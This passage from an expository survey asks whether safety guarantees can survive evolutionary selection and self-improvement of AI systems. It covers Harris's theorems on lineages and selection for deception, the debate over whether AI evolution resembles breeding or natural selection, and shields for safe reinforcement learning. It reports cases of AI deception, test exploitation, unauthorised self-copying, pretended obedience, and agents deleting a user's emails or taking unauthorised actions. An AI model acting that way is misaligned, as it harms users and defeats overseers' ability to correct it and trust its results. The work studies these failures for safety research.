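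*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in software. Language models repeatedly edited small programs to make them cheaper to run. The programs had to check permissions before acting. One way to save money was to store the answer to a permission check and repeat the check only when the permission's version number changed. All the programs passed the initial tests. After four generations, the researchers changed the environment so that, for example, someone could withdraw a permission at its source without changing the version number. Of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then took unauthorised actions. The original programs, which checked every time, stayed correct.

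In a second experiment, evolution drew on an archive of programs and their scores. When the archive kept its old scores, 22 of 48 runs continued to select unsafe programs, although every affected archive also contained a correct one. Selection worked as designed, but it used high scores that the unsafe programs had received in an earlier environment. When the researchers updated the scores and continued the search, all 48 runs ended with programs that passed the original tests, but three were still unsafe on independently written tests.

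### Changing variation and too little time

The variation operator can evolve too. Packard and colleagues list the evolution of evolvability as one of the main kinds of open-endedness, and it includes systems whose genomes encode their own genetic operators. This could break a condition of results such as Benford and Lehre's retention theorem. In the theorem's worked example, a pair of strategies had to survive mutation unchanged with probability above 79 per cent. For long strings, a mutation rate of 0.1 gives 82 per cent. If the genomes controlled their own mutation rate and it drifted to 0.2, the probability would fall to 67 per cent, below even the 72 per cent needed in a zero-sum game.

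Replacing the language model that rewrites programs can also change the results. In the first permissions experiment, all three models worked from the same objectives and initial tests, but the programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail differently, by not completing permitted work, and those optimised by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. Some agents also edit the instructions that guide them. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

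New moves also interrupt convergence. In the earlier example of two players with a shared budget, the bound of Ding and colleagues guaranteed an average violation of at most 0.1 only after about 32 million episodes. If a new kind of move appeared once in a million episodes, about 32 would appear in that time, and each could require a new proof.

### Does competition matter more than the reward?

Even if the reward function stays fixed, much of the selection pressure on an agent in a rich simulated world comes from other agents. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo therefore expects most of the agent's behaviour not to be very sensitive to the details of the reward. For example, an agent may do better with allies and a store of resources whether it is rewarded for food or for territory.

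A designer could add a penalty for undesirable behaviour, but Ngo points out that it isn't clear what "undesirable" means in a simulation. The tasks exist only to develop general skills, so hoarding virtual food harms nobody. But an agent that learned to amass resources in the simulation could cause harm later. Suppose it receives a little extra training to run a company. It would look like a good chief executive whether it had given up its old goal or had realised that it could gain more resources later by pretending to be obedient now. Ngo thinks pretence is more likely because it takes only one further inference, whereas giving up the goal means undoing something that long training reinforced.

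As a remedy, Ngo proposes rewarding obedience to human instructions during the long competitive phase, and choosing instructions that often oppose what the agents already want. Commenters on the post objected that if an automatic test rewards agents told to jump for their time off the ground, it may select agents that leap off cliffs. They also objected that agents might learn to obey only because obedience helps them survive. One reply was that obedience training might work better if it started a fifth of the way through training instead of near the end.

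The small games in earlier sections support only part of Ngo's argument. Rock disappeared from every equilibrium when the harmful move R′ gained an advantage of a hundredth of a point over it, so a tiny change in a reward that directly affects a behaviour can greatly change that behaviour. The argument is more convincing for behaviour that helps under almost any reward, such as gathering resources. It relies heavily on one example, human evolution, and Ngo's remedy works only if rewards can shape what agents want. The argument gives good reason to doubt that a designer can control agents' motives with a simple reward for food, but it doesn't show that no reward could do so.

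### Many goals behind one score

Selection acts only on what candidates do while being scored. Suppose a strategy chooses one of three responses in each of 20 situations, and the tests cover 15 of them. Any set of test results is then compatible with 3⁵ = 243 strategies.

Adding tests as evolution proceeds may not help. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) constructs a program that changes as tests are added. At stage t, the tests cover inputs 0 to t, and the program gives acceptable answers on those inputs and unacceptable answers on all later ones. It therefore passes every test at every stage while still failing on infinitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that such a program is unlikely to arise by accident, but the construction shows that passing every test at every stage doesn't prove a program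 acceptable on all inputs.

AI researchers have studied the resulting uncertainty about goals. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed learned optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues an objective of its own. That objective may match the designer's during training but differ afterwards. Researchers later studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though the designer's reward is correct.

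In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that the same training examples can teach models different values. They trained two copies of a language model on identical conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had read documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations were compatible with both values, and the earlier documents determined which one each model learned.

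Training directly on a test can therefore improve the score without changing the goal much. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on situations that resembled a test in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The models then misbehaved less on the test but not in separate audits. Training on examples of the model declining to misbehave lowered the test rate from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples that included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas worked as well on the test and better in a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even a rate of zero on their tests would not guarantee safety in every situation.

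Other attempts to shape models broadly have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained one model on stories of AI systems behaving well and another on stories of AI systems behaving badly. The two models differed on questions that resembled the stories, but the difference shrank on less similar tests and disappeared when the models acted as agents. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) had more success by rewarding traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. The trained model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking elsewhere.

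Good behaviour can therefore generalise well beyond the training examples, though no known theorem predicts how far. These experiments also trained models without a population of rivals. Competition could select against safe behaviour if that behaviour lowers performance, and *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that safety training lowers performance on reasoning tasks.

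### What Rice's theorem rules out

A designer might want to check what each new program does by inspecting its code instead of testing it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can do this for every program. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others don't, provided the property depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given player ever uses F. For any program Q that makes no moves itself, we can write a player that runs Q to the end and then plays F. This player uses F if and only if Q stops, so the procedure would determine whether any such Q stops, which Turing proved impossible.

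In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this kind of argument that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligent machine would stay contained, because it might run any program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER added that a system can be predictable in principle and still be too complex to predict in practice. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) goes further and argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, so it may be possible to decide such traits.

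CSER's reply is less reassuring when a variation operator writes the programs, because those programs may well be arbitrary. A designer can restrict the operator to parts that have proofs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a finite set of proven components and safe ways of combining them can generate infinitely many systems with the same guarantee. They also recommend systems that always stop, because if the inputs have a fixed size, a designer could in principle check them all. But a 100-bit input has about 10³⁰ possible values, which is too many to check in practice. Running a model in a loop, as most AI agents do, can also remove the guarantee that the whole system stops.

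Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. For some rewriting procedures, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stay safe, or stay unsafe, after the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will be, and that a system can be permanently certified only once its behaviour stops changing.

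This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which rules out one algorithm that works for every program but allows proofs about rewriting procedures that designers have deliberately restricted. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewrite removes its answer for every input except zero, so a safe program will predictably become unsafe. Lasting certification doesn't require a system to stop changing either. A player could change its strategy for ever and still never play F if every rewrite provably preserved a final step that replaced F with rock.

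### Control and creativity

Such restrictions may also exclude useful discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues regard this tension between control and creativity as the central safety problem of open-ended search. Like an economic regulator, the designer sets incentives and conditions instead of specifying a product. Small changes in the conditions can have large and unexpected effects, though the researchers think there may be higher-level regularities that a designer could use.

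Biology provides evidence for both views. People bred wolves into dogs, and a breeding experiment made foxes tame in only 30 generations, so people can successfully shape creatures that have already evolved. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused severe ecological damage and failed to fix the problem they were brought in to solve. The dog and fox breeders could see and select the trait they wanted, whereas nobody controlled what the toads did in their new environment.

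Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments to measure how much control is possible. Researchers could run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. They could also train a controller to choose incentives that lead to a specified result. A test called selective discovery would require a search to find as many different robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Ecoffet and colleagues say they offer "few confident recommendations", and question whether agents should always share the objective of the search that produced them. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, comes from pursuing other ends.

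Sheth and colleagues argue that a system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety together. They support this with arguments and examples, not a theorem. OpenClaw reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry.

Proposed safeguards include overseers that evolve alongside the system, continual testing, and rules the system must never break. These rules have to survive the system's changes to itself. In one reported case, an OpenClaw agent compressed its memory, lost an instruction to ask before acting, and began deleting its user's emails.

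Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe, and limiting how much more complex each product can be than the last. But a limit on each step doesn't limit the total. If each product can be 1 per cent more complex than the one before, complexity can grow about 21,000-fold in a thousand steps. If each accepted behaviour counts as a new safe starting point, the system can also move any distance from the original ones in small steps. A fixed set of starting points prevents this drift but also limits the novelty the system can reach.

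### How open evolution has to be

Open-endedness comes in degrees. Sheth and colleagues place AI systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with agents that have lasting memories in between. Packard and colleagues note that researchers often define a very large space of possible entities and start evolution in a small part of it. Such a system can keep producing novelty until it exhausts the space. As of 2019, no artificial-life model had matched the open-endedness of biological evolution. In Sharma's more recent *Genesis*, the complexity of the agents levelled off.

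A proof can cover a huge space of strategies without listing them. Suppose players of rock-paper-scissors can remember the last ten rounds. Those rounds can go in 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways, and a strategy can assign any of the three moves to each. Evolution could never try all these strategies, but none of them can play a fourth move if the program that runs the match accepts only rock, paper and scissors. A proof that relies only on this fixed set of moves therefore holds whichever strategies evolve.

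Novelty alone therefore doesn't make a guarantee impossible. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their formal account of how alignment can lapse requires novelty, learnability and an assumption about human values. A fixed boundary is much harder to find for systems that change their own memory, tools and code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open problem which safety properties can remain invariant through a sequence of different kinds of update, and under what assumptions.

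## What can be proved when AI systems design their own successors?

An AI system that designs its successor need not make small, random changes. One rewrite can produce a program with almost nothing in common with its parent, and later programs may never return to an earlier design. This is far from the conditions of Fisher's theorem, which assumes no mutation. Harris therefore models self-designing AI separately and proves several results about the long-run effects of selection.

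### A tree of programs

In Harris's model, programs produce successors and people decide how much computing power to give them. Let Q(n, m) be the probability that program m produces program n as its successor, and let f(m), the fitness of m, be the amount of computing power that people give m's descendants. People control f but not Q, because what a program produces depends only on its code and the computer that runs it. If people run none of a program's successors, its fitness is zero.

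The amount of program n in the next generation is the sum of Q(n, m) f(m) y(m) over all m, where y(m) is the current amount of program m. For example, if a program with fitness 2 produces design A three quarters of the time and design B otherwise, one unit of it leaves 1.5 units of A and 0.5 units of B.

Harris models descent as an infinite tree in which no position recurs, so even an exact copy counts as a new point. He justifies the infinite tree by the number of possible programs. The number that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

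### The growth of a lineage

A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to its success. Suppose program A has fitness 3 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 0.5 and all its descendants have fitness 1.05. After one generation A's line is six times as large as B's, but B's line overtakes it about 37 generations later.

Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent. Let Z(n, s) be the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of n. The lineage exponent is

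g(n) = lim Z(n, s)^(1/s) as s → ∞,

which is the average factor by which the line grows per generation. In the example it is 1 for A and 1.05 for B. The average is a geometric mean, so a line whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2. The limit doesn't always exist. If fitness is 1 for a long period, 2 for a vastly longer one, then 1 for one longer still, the average keeps swinging between 1 and 2. Harris handles such cases with an upper and a lower exponent, which mark the top and bottom of the swing.

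The exponent can never rise from parent to descendant. Suppose one unit of n leaves an amount c of program m after k generations. All of m's descendants are also descendants of n, so

Z(n, t + k) ≥ c × Z(m, t).

Over many generations the constant c and the delay k stop mattering, because the t-th root of any positive constant tends to 1. The parent's exponent is therefore at least as large as the child's, g(n) ≥ g(m). This holds even if the child is much fitter than its parent, because the parent's exponent already accounts for the child's prospects.

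The takeover criterion compares two groups that together make up the whole population. If the lower exponent of one group is greater than the upper exponent of the other, even slightly, the first group's share tends to 1. If two lineages start at the same size and one has 5 per cent higher fitness, it outnumbers the other by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 to 1, after 100 generations. If the fitter lineage starts with a billionth of its rival's numbers, it catches up after about 425 generations.

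### When fitness rises to its maximum

Nothing in the model so far makes fitness increase. If each program has only one possible successor and the fitnesses along the line are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, fitness falls toward zero. Selection can't prevent this because there is never more than one program to select from.

Harris considers two conditions that limit such decline. The weaker one, η-preservation, requires every program to produce a successor at least as fit as itself with probability at least η. If a program has fitness f, its descendants along lineages that never lose fitness multiply by at least ηf per generation, so the program's exponent is at least ηf. The long-run geometric mean of the population's mean fitness is therefore at least ηf\*, where f\* is the maximum reachable fitness, or the value that reachable programs approach if none attains it.

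This floor can be as low as 0.2 when η = 0.1 and f\* = 2. Mean fitness may also never settle. In one of Harris's examples, a main line of programs with fitness 1 keeps starting side branches, whose fitness alternates between zero and a positive value. If η and that positive value are both ½, mean fitness ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.625.

The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. With η = 0.1, if a program of fitness 2 produces an ordinary copy of itself a tenth of the time, its unbroken line of ordinary copies shrinks to a fifth of its size each generation, while its locked copies double in number.

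Harris proves that under η-locking, if f\* is finite, the population's fitness concentrates at f\*. To see why, we can again take η = 0.1 and f\* = 2, and divide the population into two groups, with locked programs of fitness above 1.9 in the first and all other programs in the second. The second group grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Its members with fitness of 1.9 or less cannot exceed that rate. Any member with higher fitness is unlocked, so at least a tenth of its successors are locked copies that join the first group, and its contribution to the second group is at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

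Locked programs only copy themselves, so the first group never loses members to the second. Some reachable program has fitness above 1.9, say 1.95, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 per generation. By the takeover criterion, the first group's share tends to 1. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so almost all the population eventually has fitness above any such threshold, however close to 2.

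A laboratory could impose locking by reserving a tenth of each program's allocation for frozen copies. But the theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and it treats the population as continuous amounts. In the model, a design that programs produce once in a billion attempts therefore always appears in a tiny amount that then grows, while a laboratory running a few thousand programs might never see it. Almost every program in the final population is also locked, so the population reaches its maximum fitness by mostly ceasing to design anything new.

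### Unlimited fitness and unlimited harm

The proof fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program can be so fit that its offspring vastly outnumber all the locked copies made before it. Suppose each program on a main line is fitter than the last by a large and growing ratio. A tenth of each main-line program's successors are locked copies, another tenth continue the main line, and the rest have zero fitness. In every late generation, about 80 per cent of the population then has zero fitness, although mean fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that if reachable fitness is unbounded, mean fitness always becomes arbitrarily high at some times, but leaves open whether it can keep falling back to low levels.

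A designer can avoid this problem by capping the score. But all programs that reach the cap tie, so selection can't favor a harmless one over one that reaches the cap by harmful means.

Even with a finite maximum, high fitness doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Harris gives each program a utility, which is its value to people and may be negative. Expected utility is the sum of these utilities, weighted by the programs' shares. If the average utility of programs at each fitness level is bounded and changes continuously with fitness, expected utility converges to the average at f\*. That average could still be low if people chose the wrong fitness function.

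If harm is unbounded, convergence doesn't guarantee even that. Suppose the share of dangerous programs halves each generation, but the damage each could do triples. After ten generations their share is about a thousandth of what it was, while the expected damage is nearly 58 times as great. In Harris's example, a program's utility is the logarithm of its fitness, so a single program with zero fitness makes total utility minus infinity, even if every other program is close to the maximum.

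### Selection for deception

Harris next supposes that people judge programs partly by impressions, so that a program can gain computing power by deceiving them. Its fitness is the sum of two parts,

f = f(capability) + f(deception),

and each successor's capability varies independently of its deception strategy. Under η-locking with finite maximum fitness, both parts converge to their maxima.

The proof relies on the two traits varying independently, so some reachable programs combine nearly the best capability with nearly the best-rewarded deception. The maximum total fitness is therefore the sum of the separate maxima. If capability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 0.5, the maximum is 10.5, and the earlier theorem shows that mean fitness converges to it. Capability can't contribute more than 10, so deception's mean contribution must converge to the full 0.5.

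Deception spreads here even though it adds far fewer points than capability. If two equally capable programs have 10 points each and one gains another 0.5 from deception, its 5 per cent advantage gives its lineage a lead of 131 to 1 after 100 generations. Neither program needs to want to deceive or to understand how people select programs.

However, selection favours deception only when it raises fitness. If judges catch most lies and cut the liars' allocations, honesty may be the best-rewarded strategy, and selection will then favour it. If they catch only crude lies, selection will favour subtle ones.

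The theorem's outcome also depends on the assumption that the traits are independent. Suppose instead that each program has a fixed amount of effort to divide between doing its task well (capability) and impressing the judges (deception). If a unit of effort earns 1 point through capability and 0.8 through deception, selection eliminates deception. If deception earns 1.2 points, selection eliminates capability, which is worse than the outcome in the theorem.

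### Scores without human judges

Harris's remedy is to allocate computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs then gain no advantage by deceiving humans, because no human judges them. Harris acknowledges that programs could still evolve to exploit the test.

This limit is serious because the same theorem applies when "deception" in the formula means the points a program gains from flaws in the test. If these points vary independently of capability, selection drives them to their maximum too. The program that deleted its target files and received a perfect score gained its points this way, without a human judge to deceive.

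*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a case that has elements of both deceiving a judge and exploiting a test. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so its cars passed but polluted more on the road. The test measured exhaust gases rather than anyone's opinion, but the software still misled the regulators who relied on it.

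Objective scoring also doesn't select against deception. If deception has no effect on the score, selection neither favours nor disfavours it, as with the harmful move R′. Some qualities, such as giving sound advice, are hard to score without asking a person.

A more ambitious version of the remedy would score programs by what can be proved about them. *Formal Verification*, a post in the series *Structure and Guarantees*, proposes this for evolutionary search, arguing that checking code mathematically can give much faster feedback and strong guarantees. A sound proof checker would be harder to exploit than a list of test cases because a proof can cover every input. But it would reward only properties that someone had managed to write down, so the expression link would still depend on the designer.

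### Lineages that never meet

The model's most restrictive premise is that lineages don't interact. A program's fitness is a fixed number that doesn't depend on which other programs are in the population. Competition affects only each lineage's share of the population, because a lineage that grows faster leaves a smaller fraction for the others. Harris also leaves out communication, coalitions, and any response by people or programs to what the population is doing.

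Rock-paper-scissors violates this premise. Suppose one locked lineage always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, and each program's fitness is 2 plus its average score against the population. The locked copies never change, but their fitness depends on which rivals are common. The lineages' shares of the population spiral outwards, as they did for players reproducing in separate generations, so neither the concentration theorem nor the takeover criterion applies.

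Locking a program therefore preserves its code but not its success against later rivals. A frozen copy of KataGo, for example, lost almost every game to an adversary trained against it.

A designer can restore the premise by scoring every program against the same fixed opponents. Suppose the opponents play rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the programs may also use the forbidden move F. A program that always plays F then has fitness 3, and one that never plays F has fitness 2. Locking ensures that F takes over if the tree contains a program that always plays it, but F never appears if no reachable program uses it. The designer can't tell which case applies without knowing which programs are reachable, and people don't control that part of the model.

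*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models, which include interaction between populations. An indicator can signal that a population is becoming dangerous, but unlike a theorem, it doesn't guarantee how the population will behave.

Real AI systems also share parts, but Harris's tree rules out merging two codebases or reusing part of an older system. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that developers share improvements freely across lineages, especially when they publish their code, so lines of descent become tangled. If a weak lineage can borrow its rival's best component, its prospects depend on which rivals it has, so no exponent calculated from its own descendants will predict how it fares.

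### Wolves or dogs?

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Harris's theorems yet, but researchers were already debating whether selection among AI systems resembles natural selection. Hendrycks argues that it does and that it will favour selfish systems, which spread at the expense of others whether or not they intend to. AI agents vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others, which satisfies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

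Competition then favours any trait that makes companies keep and copy an agent. Being useful is one such trait, but so are merely appearing useful and being hard to switch off. Hendrycks also compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught breaking it. The second will usually do better because it has all the first agent's options and more.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals. They think the important question is who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people decided to develop and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made varied copies of itself. The two philosophers therefore regard AI systems as domesticated, but they add that this doesn't make the systems safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

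Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argues that breeders under competitive pressure select what keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development already counts as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded safety. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its developers understand it less well. The comparison is weaker still for deception, because the market can punish an airline for a crash that everyone sees, but customers can't punish a deception they haven't noticed.

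Harris's model helps to separate the two positions because it describes complete domestication. In it, people decide which programs reproduce, but deception still reaches the level that is rewarded most. Control over reproduction therefore isn't enough to prevent deception if the people who choose the programs can be fooled.

Boudry and Friederich object that explanations of this kind are nearly circular, because an AI system would hide selfish aims from its breeders only if it already had such aims. This doesn't affect Harris's result, which requires no aims. They also argue that deception would have to build up over many generations without provoking designers to select against it. This objection does affect the result, because Harris fixes the fitness function at the start, so the people in the model never respond. Real developers could select against deception, but only if they detected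 it.

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a distinction in *Evolvable AI* similar to that between domestic and wild animals. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises without such control. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the three researchers overstated how close it was.

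Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports their argument. If a program fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. Selection can't remove a fault that doesn't affect the score. If the program were then used a million times a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

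Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this kind of selection is "not without risk", but notes that breeders chose dogs by appearance and behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. Boudry also argues that a language model's deception is only apparent, because deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be true of many deployed models, but in Harris's model they can depend on it. If people allocate computing power to the programs that impress them, successful deception leads to more copies, and so meets Boudry's biological definition.

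The two sides agree most about AI systems that escape human control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and accept that selection could then produce the selfish systems Hendrycks describes. They add that highly intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, which would not be blind selection. In Harris's model, though, the takeover criterion holds whether programs design their successors with great foresight or at random, as long as fitness doesn't depend on rivals.

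Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. The researchers don't attribute these abilities to evolution, but think the abilities could make an uncontrolled ecosystem possible. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

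If programs could obtain their own computing power, the takeover criterion could still apply, but people would no longer choose the fitness function, so they could not follow Harris's advice to make it bounded and objective. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to require controls on its replication. They propose supplementing existing checks with an "evolvability risk assessment" of both the model and the whole system around it.

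## Can behaviour be constrained by checks outside the objective?

Penalties and prices make unwanted behaviour unprofitable, so they fail if the designer gets the amounts wrong. A designer can instead enforce a property without changing the objective, either by blocking actions that would violate the property or by refusing to admit programs that might violate it. Both methods try to make the property an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step, however much the objective would reward violating it.

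The program that runs a match can easily refuse a single named move such as F, but it can't as easily prevent an outcome, such as a crash, that several harmless-looking moves can cause together.

### Working out which states are safe

Suppose two programs share a server. On each turn, each program either pushes, which earns it a point and uses more of the server, or yields. Both choose at the same time. The table shows how the load on the server changes.

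| Load now | Neither pushes | One pushes | Both push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | Critical | Crashed |
| Critical | High | Crashed | Crashed |
| Crashed | Crashed | Crashed | Crashed |

The designer controls one of the programs, the agent, and wants to be sure that the server never crashes, whatever the rival does. Once the load is high, it may already be too late to prevent a crash, even if the server is still running. To find out when it is too late, the designer works backwards from a crash.

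A critical load is unsafe because the rival can crash the server by pushing, even if the agent yields. A high load is also unsafe, because if the agent pushes, the rival can crash the server immediately, and if the agent yields, the rival can push the load to critical. At a moderate load, the agent can yield, which keeps the load low or moderate. At a low load, no pair of moves can raise the load above moderate. The safe set therefore consists of the low and moderate loads.

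Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, write this calculation as a recursion. If U is the set of states already found to be unsafe, each round adds every state s in which

for every action a there is a rival action b such that Δ(s, a, b) ∩ U ≠ ∅,

where Δ(s, a, b) is the set of states that could come next. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a dam. The operator has to avoid a high water level as well as a flood, because rain might come before anyone requests the electricity that would lower it.

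A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that could lead out of the safe set. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. On the server, the shield stops the agent from pushing at a moderate load and otherwise leaves it free. The proof that the server never crashes is by induction. The load starts in the safe set, and while it is there, every permitted action keeps it there whatever the rival does. The proof holds however many points a push earns, and whether the agent learned, evolved or chooses at random.

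However, the shield makes the agent easy to exploit. Once the load is moderate, a rival that always pushes can keep it there indefinitely, so the agent has to yield every turn and earns nothing. A variant without a shield could push too and earn more until the server crashed, so selection on points might favour it. The designer should therefore put the shield on the server, where it applies to every program, and not in code that evolution can change. If the shield covers both programs, they can both push at a low load and must both yield at a moderate one, so each can earn a point every second turn.

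### Learning to stay safe against an adversary

Many problems have too many states to list in a small table. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies zero-sum Markov games in which a controller must keep a quantity h at or above zero while an adversary disturbs it. The robust invariant set is the set of all states from which the controller can do this forever.

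To find this set, the researchers use a safety value. For a state x, the safety value V(x) is the lowest h that will occur from then on if the controller acts as safely as possible and the adversary as harmfully as possible. It satisfies

V(x) = min{h(x), max(u) min(a) V(x′)},

where u is the controller's action, a is the adversary's and x′ is the next state. On the server, suppose h is 3 at a low load, 2 at a moderate one, 1 at a high one, 0 at a critical one and −1 after a crash. The safety values are then 3, 2, −1, −1 and −1, and the robust invariant set contains the two states whose values aren't negative.

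Li and colleagues train two policies together. A safety policy seeks the highest safety values, while a task policy seeks reward using only the actions that the current safety values permit. They prove that both converge to optimal policies if there are finitely many states and actions and the next state doesn't depend on chance. The set of states the method treats as safe only grows during training. If the calculations are exact, every version of the set is invariant, so a designer who stops early gets a shield that is stricter than necessary but still sound.

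The researchers also built a version with neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. They tested it on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a racing car and walking on two legs. On the cart, the adversary could push half as hard as the controller. Of the six methods tested, only the new one and a simpler version of it stayed safe in every condition. A method based on Lagrange multipliers stayed safe without an adversary but not under attack. However, the attacks came from adversaries that had trained alongside the new method. KataGo's defenders also did well against attacks they had trained on.

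An agent that starts without knowing the rules can't avoid every violation. Xiong and colleagues study an agent that treats every action as safe until it has seen otherwise, so it has to enter some dangerous states to find out which ones they are. Against an adversary, its total violation over T steps is, with high probability, at most of the order of

√(ST) + S²ABH²,

where S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions for the agent and the adversary, and H is the number of steps in an episode. Safe steps don't offset unsafe ones here, so this is a stricter measure than the net violation in the theorem on shared budgets by Ding and colleagues.

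The term S²ABH² covers the steps spoiled by new transitions. A plan can fail when a pair of actions leads to a state that has never followed it before. This can happen only once for each combination of step, state, actions and next state, so it happens at most S²ABH times, and each time can spoil one episode of H steps. With the server's five states, two actions for each player and ten-step episodes, the term is 10,000. Over a million steps, the whole bound is about 12,200, or 1.2 per cent of the steps, before including the hidden constants and logarithms. Over 100 million steps, the rate falls to 0.03 per cent. A designer might accept such a rate in a simulator, but not where a single violation would be a disaster.

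### Uncertain rules and several agents

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much a designer gains from knowing the rules in advance. In one of its simulated grids, an agent had to reach a goal before an adversary caught it. With a shield designed for the adversary's worst-case moves, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. In another grid, the agent could slip into lava by chance, so the shields allowed a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. An agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward there, but it kept having accidents throughout training.

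Designers rarely know such probabilities exactly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a set of possible probabilities and assumes the worst of them. Its shields provably permit every policy that is safe under that assumption and no others. The set can be estimated from samples. For example, if an action has caused no crash in 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of causing one is below 0.3 per cent, and a cautious shield would assume 0.3 per cent. In experiments, shields built from samples kept agents safe in unknown environments, and the agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

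A rival whose choices affect the samples could undermine this method by behaving well while the designer collects data and saving its worst moves for later. Similarly, the player Min in the game by Asadi and colleagues could hide most of the game during training.

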